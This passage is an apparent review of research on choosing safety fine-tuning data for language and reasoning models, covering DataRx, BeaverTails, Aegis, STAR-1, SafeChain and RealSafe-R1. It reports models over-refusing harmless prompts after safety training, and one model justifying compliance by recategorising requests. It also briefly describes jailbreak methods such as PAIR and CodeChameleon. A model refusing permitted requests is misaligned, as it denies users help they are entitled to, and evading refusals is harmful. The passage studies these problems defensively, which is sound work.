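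The loss function suggests why. Training on an example that the model already gets right barely changes the model. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.95, the gradient that pushes up that word's score has a size of 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. If the probability is 0.05, the size is 0.95, 19 times as large. The hard requests may also have differed in subject or subtlety, but differences in how well the refusals were written can't explain the result, because the responses were identical.

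DataRx replaces the division into easy and hard with a continuous score. It uses the same kind of references as LARF, 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 with compliant answers, but reverses the sign of LARF's score and includes every layer. The refusal score of a request and response, d, is therefore its similarity to the average refusal minus its similarity to the average compliant answer, averaged over all L layers:

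R(d) = (1/L) Σₗ [cos(hₗ(d), refusal averageₗ) − cos(hₗ(d), compliant averageₗ)]

Here hₗ(d) is the final token's activation at layer l. Suppose a model has two layers, with similarities of 0.70 and 0.60 at the first and 0.50 and 0.32 at the second. The differences are 0.10 and 0.18, and the refusal score is their mean, 0.14.

Zhang and colleagues average over layers because the best single layer varies between models and finding it takes extra tests. Their DataShield filter used one layer, but they don't compare the two approaches here.

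The safety adaptation score then compares the reference response in the safety dataset with the response the model gives on its own:

safety adaptation score = R(request with reference response) − R(request with model's own response)

DataRx ranks the candidates by this score and adds the highest to the task data. Zhang and colleagues give real scores for several requests, including these three, rounded to four decimal places:

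| Request | Reference response | Model's own response | Safety adaptation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to deface Mount Rushmore | Refuses: 0.1402 | Talks at length: −0.1000 | 0.2403 |
| How to rob the Louvre | Refuses: 0.1480 | Refuses: 0.1716 | −0.0236 |
| How to slip an insect into someone's food | Offers advice: −0.1079 | Refuses: 0.1635 | −0.2714 |

The Mount Rushmore example ranks near the top because the model answers the request and the reference refuses it. The Louvre example would teach the model almost nothing. The insect example, which ranks at the bottom, would teach it to answer a request it currently refuses.

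A high score doesn't always mean the model's own response was dangerous. Zhang and colleagues describe the Mount Rushmore response as containing harmful suggestions, but the excerpt they print calls the question intriguing and then warns that defacing the monument is illegal. Because the score measures how much a response resembles a refusal, an example that replaces a careful discussion with a flat "no" may also score highly.

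Zhang and colleagues also ranked examples by the refusal score of the reference response alone, to test whether the model's own response adds anything. They kept the top 100 examples from each ranking. The table shows the average attack success rate on HarmBench, DirectHarm4 and HEx-PHI.

| Model and safety dataset | Reference response only | Both responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, Aegis | 3.36% | 0.67% |
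| Llama3-8B, BeaverTails | 6.74% | 3.22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Aegis | 2.26% | 0.95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BeaverTails | 2.53% | 1.63% |
| Mistral-7B, Aegis | 4.67% | 1.76% |
| Mistral-7B, BeaverTails | 45.36% | 40.22% |

Using both responses was better every time, by 0.9 to 5.1 points. The simpler score still found effective examples in most cases, and it needs no responses from the model, whereas the full method must generate one for every candidate and repeat this for each new model. Zhang and colleagues give no running times.

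### Results on seven tasks

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or 69 to 102 per task, and trained for one epoch at the higher learning rate. Llama Guard classified the responses to the same three sets of harmful requests. The table gives the average attack success rate over the seven tasks, first with safety examples from BeaverTails and then with examples from Aegis. "Rewritten" refers to Eiras and colleagues' method of using a language model to put safety examples into the format and style of the task.

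| Safety data added | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24% | 19.06% | 78.75% |
| Random | 59.23% / 7.50% | 50.08% / 13.77% | 88.31% / 37.77% |
| Longest responses | 50.19% / 53.74% | 56.74% / 57.25% | 86.44% / 83.11% |
| Rewritten | 20.46% / 6.07% | 17.69% / 9.59% | 72.59% / 30.14% |
| Category-balanced refusals | 27.89% / 6.04% | 22.65% / 5.65% | 71.72% / 32.90% |
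| DataRx | 13.70% / 4.31% | 12.29% / 4.64% | 62.43% / 29.96% |

DataRx had the lowest average in every column. The paper's abstract emphasises the fall for Llama3 with BeaverTails, from 59.23 per cent with random selection to 13.70 per cent with DataRx, but random selection is a weak comparison. It draws from the whole safety dataset, while DataRx, following Pham and colleagues, selects only from harmful requests paired with refusals. Part of the difference therefore comes from discarding unsuitable examples before ranking.

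Category-balanced refusals, the method of Pham and colleagues, are a fairer comparison because they come from a similarly restricted pool. They lower the Llama3 figure from 59.23 to 27.89 per cent, about two-thirds of DataRx's total reduction. DataRx lowers it by a further 14.2 points, which is still a large difference. With Aegis, DataRx's lead over balanced refusals was only 1.7 points on Llama3, 1.0 on Qwen and 2.9 on Mistral, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how much results varied between training runs.

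The choice of dataset often mattered more than the selection method. Random examples from Aegis protected Llama3 and Mistral better than DataRx's choices from BeaverTails did, and the two gave similar protection for Qwen. Mistral remained dangerous in both cases. With DataRx's choices from BeaverTails, Mistral's attack success rate fell to 62.43 per cent, so the model still answered most of the harmful requests unsafely.

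The averages also combine very different rates for different tasks. With Aegis and DataRx, Llama3's rate was about 1 per cent or lower for five of the tasks, but 15.0 per cent after training on code and 10.6 per cent after translation. For Mistral, the rates after code and translation were 68.3 and 62.7 per cent. Code and translated paragraphs are long, so safety data that makes up one per cent of the examples may be a much smaller share of the training text. If so, a developer should set the amount of safety data in tokens, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

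Some of the paper's figures are unreliable. A later comparison gives DataRx's average for Llama3 as 17.19 per cent instead of 13.70 with BeaverTails, and 5.48 instead of 4.31 with Aegis. A bigger problem is that, for both Llama3 and Qwen, DataRx's accuracy is identical to two decimal places on six of the seven tasks, whichever safety dataset was used. Separate training runs on different data would hardly ever agree so closely, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other. The claim that accuracy generally changed by no more than about 2 points is plausible, since the other methods show similarly small changes, but these figures add little support for it.

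### What BeaverTails and Aegis contain

Adding "safety data" tripled Llama3's attack success rate, probably because of how researchers built BeaverTails. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, collected provocative questions, mostly from Anthropic's red-teaming data, and had Alpaca-7B generate several varied answers to each. Crowd workers then labelled each question-answer pair as a whole as safe or unsafe. Unsafe pairs made up 57.32 per cent of the smaller release and 55.36 per cent of the larger one.

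Ji and colleagues included the unsafe pairs because they wanted to train moderation models and reward models, which need examples of both good and bad answers. Fine-tuning a chat model on all the pairs could make it less safe. A random sample of 100 would contain about 55 unsafe pairs, and Qi and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples to remove most of a model's refusals.

Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they drew the random baseline only from pairs labelled safe. They attribute its poor results to noisy, low-quality examples, but if they included unsafe pairs, the baseline was partly a harmful fine-tuning attack. The insect example, with its unhelpful reference response, shows that the pool they scored contained some compliant answers. It also suggests that they either ranked some examples before restricting the pool to refusals or let some compliant answers through the restriction.

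Keeping only pairs labelled safe would help but would not leave a clean set of refusals. Some harmless answers don't refuse anything, and the crowd workers agreed on the safety label only 81.68 per cent of the time. *CourtGuard* (2026) checked a sample of BeaverTails against a written safety policy and traced most of the disagreements to different definitions of harm. BeaverTails can label a pair safe when the request is harmful but the answer is a refusal, while many moderation datasets also count the intent of the request. A smaller share involved answers that gave the instructions after a disclaimer.

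Errors of this kind could explain why even the category-balanced refusals from BeaverTails left Llama3 less safe than no safety data. Genuine refusals shouldn't normally have that effect, so the classifier that selected them may have accepted some bad answers. In the Pharmacist experiments, plain refusals also gave much better protection than BeaverTails did.

Aegis is a mixed collection too. In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) built it to train moderation models and included 17,368 pairs of prompts and responses. Mistral-7B wrote most of the responses and complied with many harmful requests, so the researchers had another model write 5,200 refusals to balance them. These vary in form, and some explain the risks or offer safer help. The high share of clear refusals may be why random examples from Aegis worked fairly well.

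It may also explain why choosing the longest responses was so harmful with both datasets. Refusals tend to be short, so selecting for length would favour detailed answers to harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that long responses carry a weaker refusal signal per token, and both effects could contribute.

Replacing bad responses can be cheaper than searching for good ones. Pham and colleagues took the harmful requests from unsafe BeaverTails pairs and had GPT-4o mini write about 3,000 new refusals, which cost around $0.70 and took five hours. At every sample size, attacks succeeded less often against models trained on these refusals than against models trained on random BeaverTails pairs labelled safe. A developer could combine this with the easy-versus-hard test by finding requests that the model answers unsafely and writing refusals for them, in which case the quality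 of the dataset's original responses would hardly matter.

DataRx can also help when the pool is cleaner. With safety data generated by GR-SAP, it lowered Llama3's average attack success rate from 11.99 per cent under random selection to 3.40, and Qwen's from 9.97 to 4.73, but Mistral's only from 53.67 to 50.33. These results are better evidence for the scoring method than the BeaverTails result, because bad reference responses are less likely to explain the gains.

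### Mixing ratio and over-refusal

Adding more safety data doesn't fix a bad pool. When Zhang and colleagues varied the mixing ratio for GSM8K, adding more randomly chosen examples from BeaverTails made the models less safe, as one would expect if many of the answers were harmful. DataRx reduced this effect. With Aegis, a few safety examples sharply lowered attack success, but adding more sometimes raised it again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have overfitted to the particular risks in the chosen examples.

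Safety gains also generally came with more refusals of the harmless prompts in XSTest, as Bianchi and colleagues had found with much larger amounts of safety data. The useful comparison is therefore which method refuses fewer harmless requests at the same attack success rate. One per cent is just the ratio Zhang and colleagues used in their main experiment, so a developer would need to test several ratios with both harmful and harmless prompts.

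Restricting the safety data to refusals may contribute to over-refusal, because it discards every harmless request with a helpful answer, including any that would teach the model that killing weeds is different from killing a person. Bianchi and colleagues thought their model lacked such examples. A developer could reserve part of the safety data for them, though neither Pham and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested such a mixture.

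## A thousand safety examples for reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, often hundreds of words long, before it gives its answer. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, learned to do this through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into smaller models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on its output. A safety example for a reasoning model can include a harmful request, a refusal, and the reasoning that leads to the refusal. Someone has to decide what that reasoning should look like and which examples of it are good enough to keep.

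### How reasoning and safety training interfere

Training a model to reason can weaken its refusals, as other harmless fine-tuning does. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this with s1.1-32B, a version of Qwen-32B-Instruct trained to reason on about 1,000 examples. They then tried to restore its safety with another 1,000 examples, which either had a fixed, very short chain of thought followed by a direct refusal or came from SafeChain, a dataset with long chains of thought. The harmful score in the table is the percentage of 1,000 BeaverTails requests that drew a harmful answer, and reasoning accuracy is the average of three tests of mathematics and science.

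| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with 1,000 direct refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with 1,000 SafeChain examples | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Huang and colleagues call the loss of accuracy the safety tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance from before safety training to after, or zero if performance doesn't drop. With the direct refusals, the tax was larger than the model's entire gain from reasoning training. One likely reason is that the fixed chain of thought taught the model to think briefly about every question, including hard ones. Huang and colleagues' learning rate of 0.00005, five or ten times that of the gentler experiments below, may also have contributed.

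*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses 10,000 reasoning examples with no harmful content to study the loss of safety. A keyword search flagged 1.5 per cent of them, nearly all because the word "ricin" appeared in a science problem.

Reasoning models often keep the ability to refuse but fail to use it. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) forced the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to skip its chain of thought. The model's share of safe responses to StrongReject, a set of plain harmful requests, rose from 36.4 to 99.7 per cent. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from a model's hidden states. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted probability of refusal stayed high through most of the chain of thought, then fell sharply in the last few tokens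 before the answer.

### From 529,816 requests to 1,000 examples

STAR-1 is a dataset of 1,000 safety examples with written reasoning. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, built it on the view, familiar from LIMA, that a small set of excellent examples can do the work of a large one. They made it in five stages:

1. Collect. They gathered 529,816 harmful requests from 18 datasets. People had written some of these requests, and models or templates had produced the others.
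2. Remove duplicates. They compared requests by shared word sequences, word frequencies and text embeddings, which left 40,961. The same checks removed requests that closely resembled the test questions.
3. Write. GPT-4o sorted the requests into eight categories, such as privacy and self-harm. Each category had a written policy with an objective and rules for responding. DeepSeek-R1 received each request with its policy and wrote a chain of thought and an answer.
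4. Score. GPT-4o rated each result from 0 to 10 on three criteria, and only examples with a 10 on all three stayed. That left 2,368.
5. Balance. They removed examples from over-represented sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

The first scoring criterion, safety compliance, measures whether both the reasoning and the answer are helpful, honest and harmless. Policy relevancy measures whether the model applied only the rules that fit the request. Reasoning accuracy measures whether the chain of thought is logical and agrees with the answer.

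For the balancing stage, each example has a discard score:

discard score = share of examples from the same source × share in the same category

An example's score is zero unless its source and its category both have at least an average share of the remaining examples. Suppose 30 per cent of the remaining examples come from one source and 20 per cent concern crime. A crime example from that source scores 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. An example from the same source in a rare category scores zero, so the procedure keeps it. Each time the procedure removes the highest-scoring example, it recalculates the shares and scores.

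In one finished example, a user asks for help finding where witnesses live so that he can threaten them. The chain of thought identifies the intent, notes that the harassment policy requires a refusal, and concludes that offering any other information would be inappropriate. The answer is a refusal with a sentence about respecting other people's safety. The training example leaves out the policy itself, so the model has to learn to recall the rules. OpenAI's deliberative alignment uses the same principle, but with private data and an additional stage of reinforcement learning.

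Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the finished set took 45 minutes on eight A5000 processors. That figure excludes most of the work. DeepSeek-R1 first wrote 40,961 chains of thought and GPT-4o scored them, and Wang and colleagues then kept 1,000. The selection saves computation mainly for other developers, who can download the finished set.

### Gains in safety and losses in reasoning

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of five distilled R1 models for five epochs. They measured safety with 1,033 requests from four benchmarks. StrongReject and JBB-Behaviors contain plain harmful requests, WildChat contains toxic messages from real users, and WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests. They used Llama Guard to judge the responses. The reasoning score is the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding, science and general knowledge.

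| Model | Safe responses | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% → 90.3% | 44.2 → 43.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4% → 93.3% | 60.4 → 57.4 |
| Llama 8B | 55.7% → 94.6% | 56.3 → 55.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5% → 95.6% | 70.2 → 68.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4% → 96.1% | 74.8 → 76.1 |

Safety rose by an average of 40.0 percentage points and reasoning fell by 1.1. The safety gain is far too large to be chance, but it is less clear how much of it restored safety lost during reasoning training. Jiang and colleagues' list of source models shows that DeepSeek distilled these five from base models, which had little safety training to lose. The fine-tuned models were also safer than the official Instruct versions, by 8.1 points at 32 billion parameters.

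The loss in reasoning is harder to measure. The average weights each test equally, and AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so a single AIME answer moves a model's average by 0.67 points. On MMLU-Pro, by far the largest test with 12,102 questions, scores rose slightly in four of the five models. Coding scores fell in four of the five, by up to 5.5 points. The average loss was small in these experiments, but a developer who mainly needs a coding model should measure the loss in coding separately.

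### What scoring and written reasoning each contributed

To test whether the high scores mattered, Wang and colleagues selected from their pool another 1,000 examples with an average score of 7.7. They also trained on SafeChain, using either 1,000 random examples or the whole dataset of 40,000. Each cell gives the percentage of safe responses, then the reasoning score.

| Training data | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
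|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% / 44.2 | 45.4% / 60.4 |
| SafeChain, 1,000 random | 66.1% / 41.3 | 67.1% / 60.6 |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3% / 40.0 | 70.6% / 59.7 |
| STAR-1 pool, 1,000 medium-scoring | 76.0% / 41.6 | 83.9% / 57.7 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 top-scoring | 90.3% / 43.0 | 93.3% / 57.4 |

Averaged over the two models, the medium-scoring examples raised safety by 39.4 points and the top-scoring ones by 51.2. Strict scoring therefore added 11.9 points, a little under a quarter of the total. This may overstate or understate the value of selection, because the paper has no model trained on 1,000 random examples from the same pool. It also has no separate test of the balancing stage. Nor does it include a model trained on all 40,961 examples, so we can't tell whether 1,000 selected examples are better than the full pool, which is the usual claim for a core subset.

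An example that scores 7 or 8 may also contain an answer that partly helps with a harmful request. If so, filtering by the judge's scores helped mainly by removing faulty examples, much as most of the gain on BeaverTails came from discarding bad responses.

Even the medium-scoring examples beat 1,000 random SafeChain examples by 13.4 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to reasoning that cites a policy, but the datasets differ in other ways. A stronger model wrote the STAR-1 responses. All of STAR-1's requests are also harmful, while SafeChain's come from WildJailbreak, which includes harmless ones too. To test the policies fairly, researchers would give DeepSeek-R1 the same requests with and without the policies.

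The evidence is better on whether the chain of thought matters at all, because Wang and colleagues removed it from STAR-1 and trained on the answers alone.

| Model | Before | STAR-1 | STAR-1 without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B Instruct | 81.6% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
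| Qwen 7B Instruct | 80.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 85.0% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

For the two distilled Qwen models, removing the reasoning from the safety examples lowered safety by 25.2 points, about twice as much as replacing the top-scoring examples with medium-scoring ones. The drop was much smaller for the Llama model. The ordinary Instruct models, which don't write a chain of thought, did better when the examples had no reasoning. So the best form of a safety example depends on how the model normally responds.

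However, enough plain refusals can evidently make a reasoning model safe without written reasoning. Huang and colleagues' direct refusals brought the harmful score close to zero, and Jiang and colleagues had a similar result with 40,000 safe answers from GPT-3.5 that contained no reasoning. Those answers raised the distilled 7-billion-parameter model's safety on StrongReject to 95.2 per cent, compared with 53.4 for SafeChain. But the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.3 to 14.5 per cent. The stronger argument for including reasoning is that it protects the model's other abilities.

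### SafeChain and RealSafe-R1

SafeChain and RealSafe-R1 are larger datasets from 2025 with very different rules for choosing examples. For SafeChain, Jiang and colleagues took 50,000 requests from WildJailbreak and had the distilled 70-billion-parameter model answer each one five times. They kept a request only if Llama Guard judged all five responses safe, then chose one of the five at random, which left about 40,000 examples.

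This rule makes unsafe responses rare, but it also discards every request that the model sometimes answers unsafely. If the idea behind DataRx is right, a similar model would learn most from those requests. Discarding them may be one reason why SafeChain improves safety so little. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) also found modest gains for the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, whose attack success rate fell from 66.0 to 45.2 per cent on one measure and from 64.4 to 48.0 per cent on another.

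In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 plain harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into complying. They told DeepSeek-R1 to refuse whenever it identified a clear risk, and discarded any response that did not explicitly refuse. They had considered giving it written policies, but found that it sometimes justified complying by placing a request in a less restricted category. STAR-1's judge could catch such reasoning, so policies may work well only with strict filtering.

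Zhang and colleagues compared the two datasets on the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The harm scores run from 0 to 1. PAIR is an attack in which another language model keeps rewording a request.

| Measure | Before | SafeChain | RealSafe-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | none | 40,000 | 15,000 |
| Harm score, plain requests | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Harm score, PAIR attack | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
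| Harmless XSTest prompts fully answered | 90.8% | 97.6% | 56.8% |
| Average of four reasoning tests | 55.4 | 52.7 | 54.6 |

RealSafe-R1 was much safer with fewer than half as many examples. Zhang and colleagues report that it preserved general ability, and its average score rose by 0.8 points across five model sizes. But that average includes TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, on which every model improved. Without TruthfulQA, the average fell by 0.7 points, and coding scores fell at every size. The loss of general ability was again small, and the training used a low learning rate and a single epoch.

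STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 also differ less in amount of training than in dataset size. Training on STAR-1's 1,000 examples for five epochs means processing 5,000 examples, counting repeats, compared with 15,000 for one epoch of RealSafe-R1.

### Repairing over-refusal

RealSafe-R1's main drawback was over-refusal. The 7-billion-parameter model fully refused 88.8 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 8.4 per cent before training. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 4.8 to 18.8 per cent, and the model refused the question "How do I best execute a risky plan?" Zhang and colleagues describe the increase as slight, which is hard to accept for the smaller models. They suggest it arose because the training data contained no harmless requests.

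STAR-1 has the same gap, and Wang and colleagues tried to fill it. GPT-4o rewrote each of the 1,000 harmful requests as a similarly structured harmless one, and DeepSeek-R1 answered them. GPT-4o then rated each response from 1 to 5 for safety, reasoning quality and willingness to help. The 915 examples that scored 5 on all three became the additional set.

The XSTest score counts a full answer as 1 and a partial refusal as half. Averaged over the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, it was 68.9 per cent with STAR-1 alone and 78.1 per cent with all 915 harmless examples added. Adding them lowered safety from 94.0 to 90.3 per cent and raised reasoning from 56.3 to 57.2. For models of these sizes, Zhang and colleagues' figures give an average XSTest score of about 91 per cent before any safety training and 36 per cent with RealSafe-R1. The comparison is rough because the two groups judged responses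 separately, but STAR-1 seems to cause less over-refusal than RealSafe-R1, and the harmless examples, which nearly double the size of the dataset, undo a fair part of it. A thousand refusals may be enough to teach a reasoning model safety, but not to teach it when refusing is inappropriate.

### Newer models and disguised requests

*STAR-S* (2026) tests all three datasets on Qwen3-14B, a newer model that was already fairly safe. The table shows the model's safety scores (higher is better) on plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak.

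| Training data | Plain requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6 | 20.8 |
| SafeChain | 76.6 | 23.7 |
| STAR-1 | 99.6 | 62.5 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 100.0 | 86.2 |

STAR-1 was enough for plain requests but worked much less well against jailbreaks. It scored 12.9 on CodeChameleon, a jailbreak that hides the request in code, while RealSafe-R1 scored 42.5. A third of RealSafe-R1's examples are jailbreak prompts, so the difference may come from the content of the examples rather than their number. A thousand examples with more disguised requests might do better, but this comparison doesn't include such a set. *RAPO* (2026) uses mostly jailbreaks for the harmful part of its reinforcement learning data, with 300 jailbreak prompts and 100 STAR-1 requests.

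Training on SafeChain made Qwen3-14B less safe on plain requests. The responses in SafeChain came from an older model that was often unsafe itself, so the newer model may have learned weaker safety habits from them. A dataset that improves one generation of models can therefore harm the next.

Selecting examples with the model that will train on them may reduce this risk. Yin and colleagues do this using the refusal signal they found in hidden states, on much the same principle as DataRx. They score each safety example by subtracting the probability of refusal at the final token of the reasoning from the average probability during its stable part. If the probability averages 0.9 and ends at 0.2, the score is 0.7. If it ends at 0.85, the score is 0.05, and there is little for training to correct. Training on the highest-scoring 1 to 2 per cent of the data brought attack success on plain harmful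 requests below 5 per cent, an improvement comparable to that from selecting examples with a model judge.

The length of the reasoning may also matter. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites research in which shorter chains of thought in the safety data gave a better balance between safety and reasoning. The STAR-1 example about witnesses has only a few short paragraphs of reasoning, while a current model may think for far longer before it answers. All the safety tests in these comparisons end with a written response, so they are weak evidence about agents that use tools, which may take a harmful action many steps before they write a final answer.
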